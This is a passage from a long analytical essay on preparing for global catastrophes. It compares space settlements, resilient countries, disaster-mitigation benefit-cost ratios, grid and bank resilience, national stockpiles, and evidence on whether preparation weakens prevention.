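*V* is the value that society places on avoiding the loss of humanity, and *P* is the chance of an event that would cause it. The settlement would prevent that loss in a share *q* of such events, and the alternative on Earth in a share *a*. If *q* is no larger than *a*, safety can't justify choosing a more expensive settlement over the alternative, however likely the catastrophe is.

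In Turyshev's example, the extra cost is a thousandth of *V* and the alternative on Earth works half the time. A settlement that worked 90% of the time would be worth the extra cost if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.25%. One that worked 60% of the time would need a chance above 1%. Adding the 30-year delay lowers the first settlement's effective success rate over the century from 90% to 63%, so the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed about 0.8%, assuming the alternative on Earth was ready at once.

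These are illustrations, and Turyshev does not estimate the real risk. But his engineering results suggest that a high *q* is a long way off. He calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person every year. If it imported its electronics or medicines, it would fail some time after Earth did. Nobody knows whether people could have healthy children in the weak gravity of the Moon or Mars, and he concludes that no one can yet predict when a settlement could become independent. Distance also gives less protection against a war that spreads to the settlement or a software fault that affects both worlds. The modularity post cites Ord's suggestion that a self-sustaining settlement in Antarctica might reduce risk by a similar amount for much less money, but adds that probably few people would want to live there.

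### Why no country is safe from everything

Most people will never have a place in a refuge, so the protection whole countries offer matters much more to them. In August 2026 Jehn and colleagues published the first review of which places are most resilient to a wide range of global catastrophes. The review covered loss of sunlight, pandemics, and the loss of electricity and industry across a continent or more.

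The researchers began with a database search that returned 3,200 documents. One reviewer read the titles and abstracts and kept 551, and three reviewers then skimmed these and kept 147. A full reading left 75. The search had missed important work, such as much of the research on volcanoes, so the team invited specialists, who added 77 documents for a total of 152. The researchers then counted how often the documents named a country as resilient or vulnerable, and added countries that seemed to have the features the documents described.

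Australia ranked first. It grows far more food than it eats, has several climate zones, and lies in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and would probably cool less after a nuclear war in the north. The review's record of eruptions over the past 11,700 years lists no volcano there. Australia can also close its borders and forecast the solar storms that damage power grids. It was the only country the documents directly named as resilient to all three kinds of catastrophe.

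The count also measures how much attention researchers have paid to each country. A small group wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and one of its leading members, Matt Boyd, co-wrote the review. The specialists added about half of the documents without a common search method. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think less-studied countries such as Uruguay may be comparably resilient. They intend the country results as examples, not as a ranking.

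Even Australia has serious weaknesses. It imports fuel, medicines and fertiliser, its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war, and it suffers from drought, floods and bushfires. New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry. Switzerland is landlocked and therefore safe from ocean tsunamis, but it lies in the middle of a continent with many possible nuclear targets.

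Some of these weaknesses come from the same features that protect a country in other catastrophes:

| Feature | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Remoteness and borders that are easy to seal | A pandemic | After a loss of power or industry, because aid and spare parts are far away |
| A large industrial base | A loss of sunlight, because factories can switch to making food | A cyberattack or electromagnetic pulse, because industry relies on digital systems |
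| Links between power grids | A local failure, because neighbours can supply power | A failure that spreads, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025 |
| High-yield farming | A poor harvest, because there is more food to begin with | A loss of industry, because the crops need fertiliser and pesticides |
| An alliance with a nuclear power | Before a war, because it may deter an attack | During a war, because it may attract one |

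A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. Older technology sometimes withstands such shocks better. When Russian cyberattacks disrupted Ukraine's power grid, operators returned it to manual control, which might not have been possible with a more modern system.

Because of these conflicts, a single score for each country would depend on how its author weighted each danger. Jehn and colleagues found fewer such conflicts for good government. Low corruption, low inequality and public trust appeared as advantages in every kind of catastrophe, which fits the Covid-19 evidence on corruption. Governments can improve these things, but they can't change a country's location.

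### Closing off for a time or for good

Permanent self-sufficiency and the ability to disconnect for a time are very different aims. A country that made all its own medicines, fuel and machinery would pay more for them every year, and smaller countries could not make some of them at all. Planning for temporary disconnection would let a country keep trading until the danger appeared, but it would need stocks, spare parts, manual controls, and officials who had practised closing the border.

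Turyshev's formula for how long a space settlement could last without imports applies equally well to an island:

endurance = usable stock ÷ (use − local production)

Suppose a country stores enough diesel for 90 days of normal use. If rationing cuts use to 40% of normal and local biofuel meets a quarter of that, the stock shrinks at 30% of the normal rate and lasts 300 days. But if the country has only 120 days of insulin and makes none, people with diabetes who depend on it will start to die after four months, and storing more diesel will not help them. Planners should look for whichever essential supply would run out first.

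Covid-19 is evidence only for partial disconnection. New Zealand banned most foreign arrivals for 709 days but kept importing goods throughout. Governments could prepare to keep people apart while freight continues, for instance by separating ships' crews from dock workers. Boyd and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on "green zones", groups of disease-free places that would keep their borders open to one another. In a cyberattack, engineers could instead disconnect part of the power grid and run it separately until the rest was safe.

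After a severe loss of sunlight, by contrast, most countries would need to keep trading. Complete self-sufficiency becomes essential only if nobody is left to trade with, the case Jebari and Turyshev have in mind. It would be extremely expensive for a whole country but may be affordable for a few hundred people in refuges.

Temporary isolation also depends on warning, and there may be none if a disease spreads before anyone falls ill. Only people already living apart would be safe from such a disease, and they would have to be strict about visitors through all the years when nothing seemed wrong.

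## What resilience planning has achieved in other fields

Nobody has tested a refuge or a food plan in a global catastrophe, but engineers, bank regulators and governments have long prepared for smaller shocks, many of which have since occurred. Some of this preparation has repaid its cost several times over. However, much of it worked because the rest of the world was functioning normally and could help.

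### How economists calculate the savings from disaster planning

A benefit-cost ratio divides the future losses that a measure should prevent by the cost of the measure. The National Institute of Building Sciences (2018), which the US Congress chartered to bring the building professions together, counts both construction and long-term maintenance as costs. Economists give less weight to losses that lie further in the future:

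ratio = [L ÷ (1 + r) + L ÷ (1 + r)² + … + L ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ] ÷ C

*L* is the loss the measure prevents in an average year, *r* is the yearly discount rate, *n* is the number of years the measure lasts, and *C* is its cost. Suppose raising a house for $10,000 would prevent $200,000 of damage from a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average loss prevented is $2,000 a year. Over 50 years at a discount rate of 3%, this is worth about $51,000 today, so the ratio is about 5 to 1. At 7%, it is worth less than $28,000 and the ratio falls below 3 to 1. The institute has questioned whether 7%, the rate federal rules then set, makes economic or ethical sense.

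The institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives some of the best-documented results. The first three rows of the table compare the 2018 model building codes with those of about 1990, for one year's new buildings.

| Measure | Cost | Losses prevented over time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake rules | $600 million | $7 billion | 12:1 |
| Hurricane rules | $540 million | $5.6 billion | 10:1 |
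| Building one foot above the expected flood level | $90 million | $550 million | 6:1 |
| All federal grants for disaster protection since 1995 | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 |
| Federal grants against wind damage | $13.6 billion | $70 billion | 5:1 |

These ratios depend on what the economists include. In the last row, $62 billion of the $70 billion is the value they place on preventing deaths, injuries and trauma. If they counted only property, insurance, lost business and living costs, the losses prevented by the wind grants would total $8 billion, less than the grants cost. The grants may still be an excellent way to save lives.

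The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives a higher figure in its report *Resilience Pays* (2025), which states that $1 spent on reducing disaster risk brings "an average return of $15" in recovery costs avoided. The only source it cites is an earlier UNDRR text, and the office's web page *Our impact* puts the saving at "up to" $15, a maximum rather than an average. The report's own conclusion gives ratios of between 2:1 and 10:1 "or more". It is therefore safer to treat $15 as a good result than as an average.

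*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) calculates that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster damage and federal spending across US counties. They estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the following term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved about $49 million, while the extra spending came to $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one term. Adding the savings in later terms, after allowing for interest and wear, roughly doubled the figure. Healy and Malhotra caution that this is an average for past projects. If governments had funded the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less.

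Economists can make such estimates because floods, storms and earthquakes happen often somewhere in the world and people record the damage. Healy and Malhotra had more than 15,000 county results to compare. According to UNDRR, earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves account for over 95% of direct disaster losses in the past two decades. But Boyd and Wilson (2025) point out in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* that this total leaves out pandemics, which tend to do more harm than all the other disasters combined.

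Nobody has comparable records for a global catastrophe. If the true frequency of an event could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, a ratio of 6:1 could be anything from 0.6:1 to 60:1. The method also values losses at the prices of a working economy, where a family whose house floods can rent another and builders can bring in timber from the next state. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no houses to rent and no timber to buy, so the usual prices would understate the harm.

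Christchurch, New Zealand, had prepared for natural hazards before major earthquakes struck in 2010 and 2011. In the 1990s engineers, businesses and officials studied how such hazards might damage the city's power, water, roads and communications, and they published their findings in 1997. Helm credits the study with prompting many upgrades that helped critical services escape damage or recover quickly. The electricity company spent about NZ$6 million on strengthening its network and estimated after the earthquakes that it had saved several times that amount. Even so, Christchurch still needed rescue teams from several other countries.

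### Restarting a power grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers begin with "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric dams, which can start without outside power. Each one supplies the lines around it and helps other power stations to start, forming an island of the grid. Operators then match the islands' frequencies and join them.

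Spain and Portugal had a blackout on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which reports the findings of a 49-member panel convened by Europe's grid operators, attributes the failure to several interacting causes, including weak voltage control. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected, which pushed it up further and led more generators to disconnect. Disconnecting protects a generator's equipment, but here it helped bring down the whole system. Europe's main grid had never had a blackout of this kind.

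The rest of the European grid separated automatically and safely, containing the blackout, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Only a small part of France lost power, and only briefly. Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30, three hours after the blackout began. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half. But some black-start plants failed at first, and operators combined hydropower with support from France and Morocco, according to a summary by the German university FAU (2025). If the blackout had covered the whole continent, France would have needed its electricity at home.

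Backup equipment also depends on supplies and access. When part of London lost power in August 2003, some hospitals with emergency generators went dark because nobody had stored diesel for them. Lodge gives this example in *The Public Management of Risk*, along with one from the English floods of July 2007, when water came within two centimetres of flooding a critical substation. Its loss could have forced up to 1.5 million people to leave their homes. Flood barriers were widely available, but some never arrived because the access roads were under water.

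In December 2015 Russian hackers broke into the computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. They also damaged the control equipment so that operators could not restore power remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power returned within about six hours. Some substations ran without normal remote control for months afterwards. A second attack, on Kyiv a year later, caused a blackout of about an hour, and operators again restored power by hand.

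The old manual switches were a backup that didn't share the computers' weakness. They were useful only because the companies still had staff who knew how to operate them, fuel for their vehicles, and usable roads. When Russia began bombing power stations and substations in 2022, manual control could not replace the destroyed equipment. Ukraine has since depended partly on electricity from its neighbours and on transformers and other equipment from abroad.

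### Why computer networks fail in unexpected ways

The internet splits a message into small packets that can travel by different routes. If a cable breaks, the computers that direct the traffic find another path, often before users notice. Companies keep copies of their data in several buildings, so a fire in one does not destroy all the copies. Designers expected broken cables and fires, and these defences work very well against them.

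The same mechanisms can spread a fault that the designers did not expect. If a program wrongly deletes a file, a system that keeps three identical copies may delete all three within seconds. In October 2021 a maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other. Other servers, which tell users' computers where to find Facebook, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This rule made sense for a single server with a bad connection, but all the servers lost contact at once and withdrew, which made Facebook unreachable for about six hours. The repair took longer because many of the engineers' tools ran on the same network.

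In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of these organisations had spare computers, but the spares ran the same software and crashed too. Technicians often had to repair the machines one at a time. One estimate put the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

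Some technology companies now switch off parts of their own systems on ordinary working days to find such weaknesses. They can do this because a failed trial inconveniences customers for only a few minutes. A government could not stop a tenth of its food deliveries to see what would happen, but it could ask one port or warehouse to work for a day without its computers.

### Banks since the financial crisis

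Before the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks had very little capital, the part of their funding that comes from owners rather than depositors or lenders. If a bank has lent out $100 billion and $7 billion of it came from shareholders, the bank can lose up to $7 billion before it owes more than it owns. After the crisis, international rules known as Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, adjusted for risk. The rules added a further 2.5% that banks can draw on in bad times, and the largest banks must hold more. In 2010 regulators estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would raise the interest rate on loans by only about 0.13 percentage points.

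Regulators also run stress tests. They imagine a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose as borrowers defaulted and prices fell, and check whether it would still have enough capital. To limit contagion, other rules generally bar a bank from lending more than 25% of its main capital to any one borrower or connected group, so that a single default cannot ruin it. But four borrowers at that limit could wipe out that capital if they all repaid nothing.

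These defences have had two serious tests. Large banks kept lending through the economic shock of 2020, which suggests that the new capital helped. But governments were also paying wages and guaranteeing loans, and central banks were buying trillions of dollars of bonds, so it's impossible to know how the banks would have managed alone.

The bank failures of 2023 were more revealing. Silicon Valley Bank in California had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The bank was exempt from the strictest rules, but the US stress tests would probably have missed its weakness anyway, because their main scenarios were recessions in which interest rates fell. The US government promised to repay all the bank's deposits, including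 those above the insured limit, and the Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme for other banks.

Ten days after that run began, the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS. Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, but customers had stopped trusting it. The Swiss central bank lent it well over 100 billion francs, and the government offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses.

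The reforms have made banks considerably safer, and neither failure set off a crisis like that of 2008. But bank resilience still depends on public rescue, which has no close equivalent in a global famine because no institution can create grain or diesel as quickly as a central bank can create money.

### What countries keep in reserve

National preparedness comes closest to what a global catastrophe would require, and countries differ enormously in how much they do.

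| Country | Preparation | Approximate coverage | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Grain reserve | 9 months of what people eat | Energy users, through a levy |
| Finland | Fuel reserve | 5 months of normal use | Mostly energy users and importers |
| Finland | Shelters | 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people | Mostly building owners |
| Switzerland | Shelters | 9 million places, about one for each resident | Mostly building owners |
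| Switzerland | Staple foods | 3 to 4 months | Consumers, through prices |
| New Zealand | Diesel | 3 weeks, under a rule that began in 2025 | Fuel importers |

Finland and Switzerland spread the cost over decades. Most Swiss shelters are in the basements of ordinary buildings, and owners use them as storerooms in peacetime. If a place costs 1,000 francs to build, nine million places cost 9 billion francs, or about 150 million a year over 60 years. Swiss food and fuel stocks cost each resident roughly 10 to 20 francs a year. A country that started from nothing in a crisis would have to pay much more and might not finish in time.

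Neither country has had to use its modern shelters in a war. They should protect people fairly well from radioactive fallout, because its radiation weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, radiation falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days, and to about a thousandth after two weeks. A shelter with food and filtered air for two weeks could save many lives, but it would not feed people if harvests failed over the following years. Spread over five years, Finland's grain reserve would supply only 15% of the grain that people normally eat.

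Finland's reserves had a smaller test during Covid-19, when the country opened its store of protective equipment while many others had almost none. But when the agency that runs the reserves tried to buy more masks abroad, it received some that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its chief executive resigned. A stockpile helps most when people have inspected and replaced its contents before the emergency, since in a worldwide shortage every buyer competes for the same goods.

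New Zealand is still debating whether to plan for global catastrophes. In August 2025 its government published a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson praised it for moving from emergency response towards preparation, but objected that it dealt mainly with familiar natural hazards and left out nuclear war and large eruptions abroad. They argue that New Zealand is most vulnerable to a long breakdown in trade, which could leave farms without fuel. They want a law that defines basic needs and requires the government to provide for them in any catastrophe. They would back this up with "Plan B" systems such as local biofuel and spare communications, and with an independent commissioner for extreme risks.

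Boyd runs a charity that works on this subject. The article does not give a total cost for these proposals, and it repeats the $15 return to support acting early, although that figure comes from ordinary disasters. The argument about trade is stronger because it does not depend on which catastrophe comes first. A country with three weeks of diesel would be in trouble after a distant war, a cyberattack on shipping or a very deadly pandemic. In a survey by Boyd, Wilson and a colleague, 56% to 63% of New Zealanders supported reforms to manage such risks.

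Support in a survey may not be enough to persuade politicians to act. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Giving reserves their own levy and agency, as Finland does, is one way to protect preparation from electoral pressure.

Plans elsewhere in Europe have grown more ambitious, but they mostly assume shorter emergencies. The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages households to prepare for 72 hours on their own. A stockpiling strategy followed that July. The European Commission has also proposed spending about €10.7 billion, or roughly €24 per resident, on civil protection and health emergencies between 2028 and 2034. Britain's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for mapping "chronic risks",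 which slowly weaken a country before any emergency begins. That autumn, Britain rehearsed its pandemic response in a large national exercise.

Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) advised the British government in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* that for global risks "true resilience is impossible in isolation". They wanted foreign aid and diplomacy to be part of national resilience, because a country's own preparations depend on what happens abroad.

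### What a global catastrophe would take away

Mutual aid works by sharing spares that not everyone needs at once. Suppose ten electricity companies each keep two spare transformers and agree to lend them. If a storm destroys 15 transformers at one company, the 20 spares are enough to replace them all. If a worldwide solar storm destroys 15 at each company, there are only 20 spares for 150 failures, so the agreement adds nothing.

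Some outside help would remain in some global catastrophes. A nuclear war in the north might leave factories and ports in the Southern Hemisphere undamaged, and a pandemic might spare a few islands. But the countries that escaped direct damage would face shortages of their own, so a reserve for such an event has to be much larger than one designed to last until help arrives.

Practice would be easier to preserve. Grid operators can rehearse a black start, which means restarting without power from neighbouring grids, and a ministry can practise running its food plan for a day without telephones. Digital Substation, a trade publication, calls for compulsory black-start tests at least every three years. But no exercise can reproduce several years of hunger, or show whether exhausted officials would still obey an agreement to share food.

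Failure rates are the hardest thing to learn in advance. If a black-start plant has passed ten tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a plant that unreliable would pass ten tests about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, engineers need 29 successes in a row. One plant tested every three years would take more than 80 years to reach that number, while 29 similar plants could reach it in a single round of tests. Planners can compare many plants, banks and flood defences, but there is only one global food system. Even engineers' estimates can be badly wrong. Helm cites work showing that structures fail thousands of times more often than predicted. A paper mill or quarantine station that passes its trials in peacetime may likewise be much less reliable when fuel, spare parts and staff are all scarce.

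## Whether preparing to survive weakens prevention

If people trust a shelter or a food plan too much, they may accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to buy a smoke alarm, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. Preparation may also take money and attention away from prevention, even if nobody feels safer. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "crowding out" is a more accurate name for this in climate policy than "moral hazard".

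### When preparation does more harm than good

Preparation backfires only if the extra risk people accept outweighs the harm it removes. Halving the damage from a catastrophe achieves nothing if the catastrophe becomes twice as likely. If it becomes only 50% more likely, the expected harm still falls by a quarter, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In general, if preparation removes a share *r* of the damage, the benefit disappears once the probability reaches this multiple of its old value:

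1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Damage that preparation removes | Rise in probability that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 90% | 900% |

If protection is weak, even a small rise in the chance of catastrophe can cancel its benefit. A shelter programme that saved a tenth of a war's victims would do net harm if it made war 12% more likely, and nobody could measure so small a change. Overconfidence in the shelters would increase the danger, since people respond to the protection they think they have. But some reduction in prevention may be sensible, because a less damaging catastrophe is worth less effort to prevent.

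### Civil defence in the Cold War

In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for $93 million for fallout shelters and promised to tell citizens how to protect their families. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* describes the craze that followed and the accompanying debate over moral questions, such as whether a family could use force to keep its neighbours out of its shelter.

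Strategists had a different objection, based on the doctrine of mutual vulnerability, which held that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy its cities in reply. If one side could shelter its population, the other's threat would deter it less. The protected side might then take more risks, and its rival might build more weapons or feel pressure to strike first. Baum cites critics in the 1960s as a precedent for moral hazard. They feared that governments would try to fight and win a nuclear war instead of preventing one.

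*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that is available online at Atomic Archive, describes two views of civil defence measures such as shelters. Some observers thought they would strengthen deterrence by making American threats to retaliate more credible. Others thought they would make war more likely by persuading people that nuclear war was "survivable" rather than "unthinkable". The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) objected that the Soviet Union had given civil defence high priority for a decade while American policymakers treated it almost as heresy.

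The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) studied the Soviet civil defence programme in 1978. According to Atomic Archive, the agency identified several motives for it, including saving lives, keeping supplies moving for a continued war effort, and convincing enemies that they could not defeat the country. The CIA estimated that a nuclear attack would cause more than 100 million Soviet casualties with less than a day to prepare, but about 20 million with more than a week. It nevertheless concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in this protection, and that the programme would not embolden them to run a higher risk of attack.

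A protective measure can look good to the government that adopts it and still make the world less safe, because the result depends on whose losses count. Suppose that, in a crisis, there is a 5% chance of a war that would cause 100 million casualties on each side, and that a week's evacuation would cut Soviet casualties to 20 million. Expected Soviet casualties would rise only if the evacuation pushed the chance of war above 25%. But American casualties would stay at 100 million, so expected casualties for the two countries combined would rise once the chance of war passed about 8.3%.

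Evacuating cities could well weaken prevention, because the other side could see it as preparation for a first strike. Atomic Archive lists a greater risk of an American attack among the reasons Soviet leaders might hesitate to empty their cities.

The historian Edward Geist compared Soviet and American civil defence programmes using archives from both countries. His summary, *Armageddon Insurance* (CISAC, 2014), concludes that domestic politics shaped both programmes, sometimes in ways that directly contradicted declared strategy. His 2019 book of the same name adds that officials in both countries regarded their own programmes as failures, and that little historical evidence supported the strategic arguments against civil defence.

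Geist's research counts against the idea that shelters made leaders more willing to fight. But neither programme he studied offered reliable protection, so his research can't show how leaders would have behaved if the shelters had worked.

Shelter programmes may have increased public opposition to nuclear weapons. In the graduate thesis *Unintended Protection Factor*, Heibel argues that government seminars, leaflets and design competitions taught Americans what fallout could do and made them more sceptical of nuclear policy. This effect is hard to separate from that of nuclear tests, which were spreading fallout at the time.

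The argument continues today over private bunkers. Critics told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that bunkers make nuclear war seem survivable and distract people from the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In ABC News' *Takeaways from the AP's reporting on nuclear bunkers*, Alicia Sanders-Zakre of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons described them as a way to "psychologically endure the possibility of a nuclear war". The reports provide no evidence that bunker owners care less about arms control. People may buy bunkers because they are already more worried than most.

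### Building behind levees

Floods offer better evidence because economists can observe what people do after they receive protection. Clark described how American flood works drew people onto the flood plains. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) measured this "levee effect" by comparing changes in house building near new levees with changes in places without them. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

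Levees can still reduce total damage even if they encourage more building. Suppose a levee raises the growth in the number of houses in an area from 2% to 3% a year. After 20 years there would be about 22% more houses than without the levee. If the levee also halves the expected damage to each house, total expected damage would still be about 39% lower. But a flood large enough to overwhelm the levee would hit more houses, so the worst case would be worse than without it.

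Research on the Mississippi is similarly mixed. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that one district's levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

Regulation can limit the hazard. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the authors' account of their study of the United States, indicates that land-use rules can offset the levee effect. But rules can also move the problem elsewhere. *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, describes how building concentrates near the edge of the regulated floodplain. False confidence may be only part of the reason, since developers look for flat land, which is often close to streams.

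A levee lets people do something they already wanted to do, such as live on cheap, flat land near a river. Cheap fossil fuels similarly tempt people to accept more global warming. The parallel with nuclear war is weaker because hardly anyone wants the war itself, though leaders may want the territory or influence they could gain by threatening one.

### Experiments on adaptation

Researchers have also tested whether hearing about ways to live with climate change makes people less willing to cut emissions. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) showed people a news article that described an irrigation technology as a way to save water, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought, depending on the version. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates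 who read the other versions, the opposite of moral hazard. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment found that discussing adaptation reduced support for emissions cuts.

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which protect the soil between or alongside the main crops. One group watched a video presenting cover crops as a way to adapt to climate change, a second watched one presenting them as a way to limit it, and a third saw no video. The first video increased support for the national policy to reduce farm emissions, while the second had no significant effect.

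The researchers then checked which farmers applied for a cover-crop subsidy that year, and neither video had affected applications. A change in stated support may therefore have little effect on behaviour. Byfuglien and colleagues also describe five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran in four countries. In two of the experiments, thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to cutting emissions.

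People may choose differently when they have to divide a fixed sum. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) gave 2,182 Germans 10 euros each to split between real projects to limit climate change and projects to help Germany adapt. Participants first read about either near-term risks to Germany or long-term risks to the world. A stronger sense of near-term national risk led participants, mainly older ones, to give more to adaptation, while a stronger sense of long-term global risk led participants, mainly younger ones, to give more to emissions cuts.

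This is evidence of crowding out, but the design guaranteed some of it because the two purposes shared a fixed budget, whereas real budgets can grow. Still, the experiment suggests that a government that warns mainly about local disasters may increase support for local protection and reduce support for global prevention.

### Experiments on geoengineering

Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth is a harder test, because it could appear to make emissions cuts unnecessary. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) recruited Americans for what they described as a study of current topics, so that participants would not guess its purpose. Each participant read one text about abortion, one about gene editing, and a third about either reflecting sunlight, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism.

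The 2,284 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks could then give some of their earnings from the study to climate charities and open links to climate petitions. They also stated their views on a carbon tax and their plans to reduce their own emissions. Reading about reflecting sunlight had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, and further tests gave evidence against an effect large enough to matter. But the sums were small, and people decided within minutes of reading a single text.

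*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,509 Americans about eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and support for clean energy. Before answering, some read about reflecting sunlight, some about cutting emissions, some about both and some about neither. Average support did not differ significantly between the groups. Reading about reflecting sunlight may have slightly increased support among people initially least concerned about climate change. It also made participants overall less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts.

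The largest test used Facebook posts that reached about 340,000 people. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner compared posts about geoengineering with ordinary climate messages to see which made people more likely to engage with a large American environmental group. They counted likes and newsletter sign-ups, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024). The geoengineering posts made little difference in either direction unless they used extreme messages or messengers.

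Antoan and colleagues cite an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which a very optimistic description of geoengineering reduced support for emissions cuts. But in other experiments, Germans who read about geoengineering became willing to pay more to offset their emissions, and some Americans who did so became more supportive of a carbon tax. The wording of the message may therefore matter more than its subject. If so, an exaggerated promise that everyone could survive a nuclear winter would be more likely to weaken support for prevention than an honest account of what a food plan could do.

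### When leaders and companies respond

All these experiments measure how the public reacts, but the public may have little control over policy. In an online discussion of Antoan and colleagues' article, Olaf Corry, who studies international relations, objected that political leaders and economic interests would largely determine how geoengineering affected emissions. He pointed out that most Americans already supported faster emissions cuts but weren't getting them. Fossil fuel companies could use the prospect of geoengineering to argue for delay even if no voter changed their mind.

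Douglas MacMartin, who researches geoengineering, agreed that surveys do not predict policy. But he doubted that people would stop cutting emissions because of geoengineering, any more than drivers run red lights because their cars have airbags. Another participant, the climate scientist Mike MacCracken, thought cheap solar and wind power had made a return to fossil fuels unlikely. Corry replied that existing investments, lobbying and the profits from oil and gas could still slow the move away from fossil fuels. Corry has the stronger argument about the evidence, since an experiment on voters can't rule out an effect on companies or ministers.

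*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models how markets and climate policy might respond to geoengineering. If geoengineering is certain to continue, it lowers temperatures, which reduces the carbon tax a planner would choose. Emissions and the value of fossil fuels then rise, and the move to clean energy slows. In the main version of the model, geoengineering also delays research into removing carbon dioxide from the air until the concentration reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

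The results change if geoengineering might suddenly stop, because the warming it had masked would then return. The model therefore treats the accumulated carbon as an "ecological debt", and research into carbon removal revives strongly because nothing else can eliminate that debt. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations. But they show that moral hazard can arise without carelessness or bad information, because a rational planner may do less to prevent a harm when protection reduces the damage it would do.

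### Whether dread prevents complacency

Baum suspects that moral hazard is relatively limited for global catastrophes. Most people probably consider such an event so horrible that preventing it is the only sensible policy, and knowing that some people would survive is unlikely to change their minds. He thinks this attitude could explain why resilience has received so little attention. Another explanation is that politicians gain little from preparing for any disaster, as Healy and Malhotra found in American elections.

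The weakness in Baum's argument is that leaders seldom choose between catastrophe and safety. In a crisis, they might choose between backing down and accepting a rise in the chance of nuclear war from, say, 1% to 2%. A leader who would never knowingly start such a war might still accept that added risk, and might be more willing to do so with access to a well-stocked bunker.

Baum acknowledges that confidence in humanity's resilience could lead people to underestimate some catastrophes, for example if they assume survivors would fully recover. He concedes that nobody has studied the question rigorously enough to reach a firm conclusion. An experiment like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's could test part of it by telling people about plans for feeding the population during a nuclear winter and then measuring their support for arms control, but the results would be weak evidence of how leaders would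 act in a crisis.

### Who benefits and who pays

Preparation can draw money away from prevention even if people remain as afraid of catastrophe as before. Cutting emissions or preventing a war benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing. Heckenhahn and colleagues call such a benefit a global public good. National adaptation is closer to a club good, which mainly benefits the members who pay for it. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), governments find adaptation easier to support because their own citizens feel the benefits directly.

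Suppose a country can spend $1 billion on either preventing a catastrophe or building a national stockpile. Prevention would save the world $10 billion in expected losses, but only $500 million of that would be the country's own. The stockpile would save the country $2 billion and everyone else nothing. A government that considers only its own citizens will build the stockpile, although prevention would do five times as much good. An agreement to share the cost of prevention could correct this, but only if other countries kept to it.

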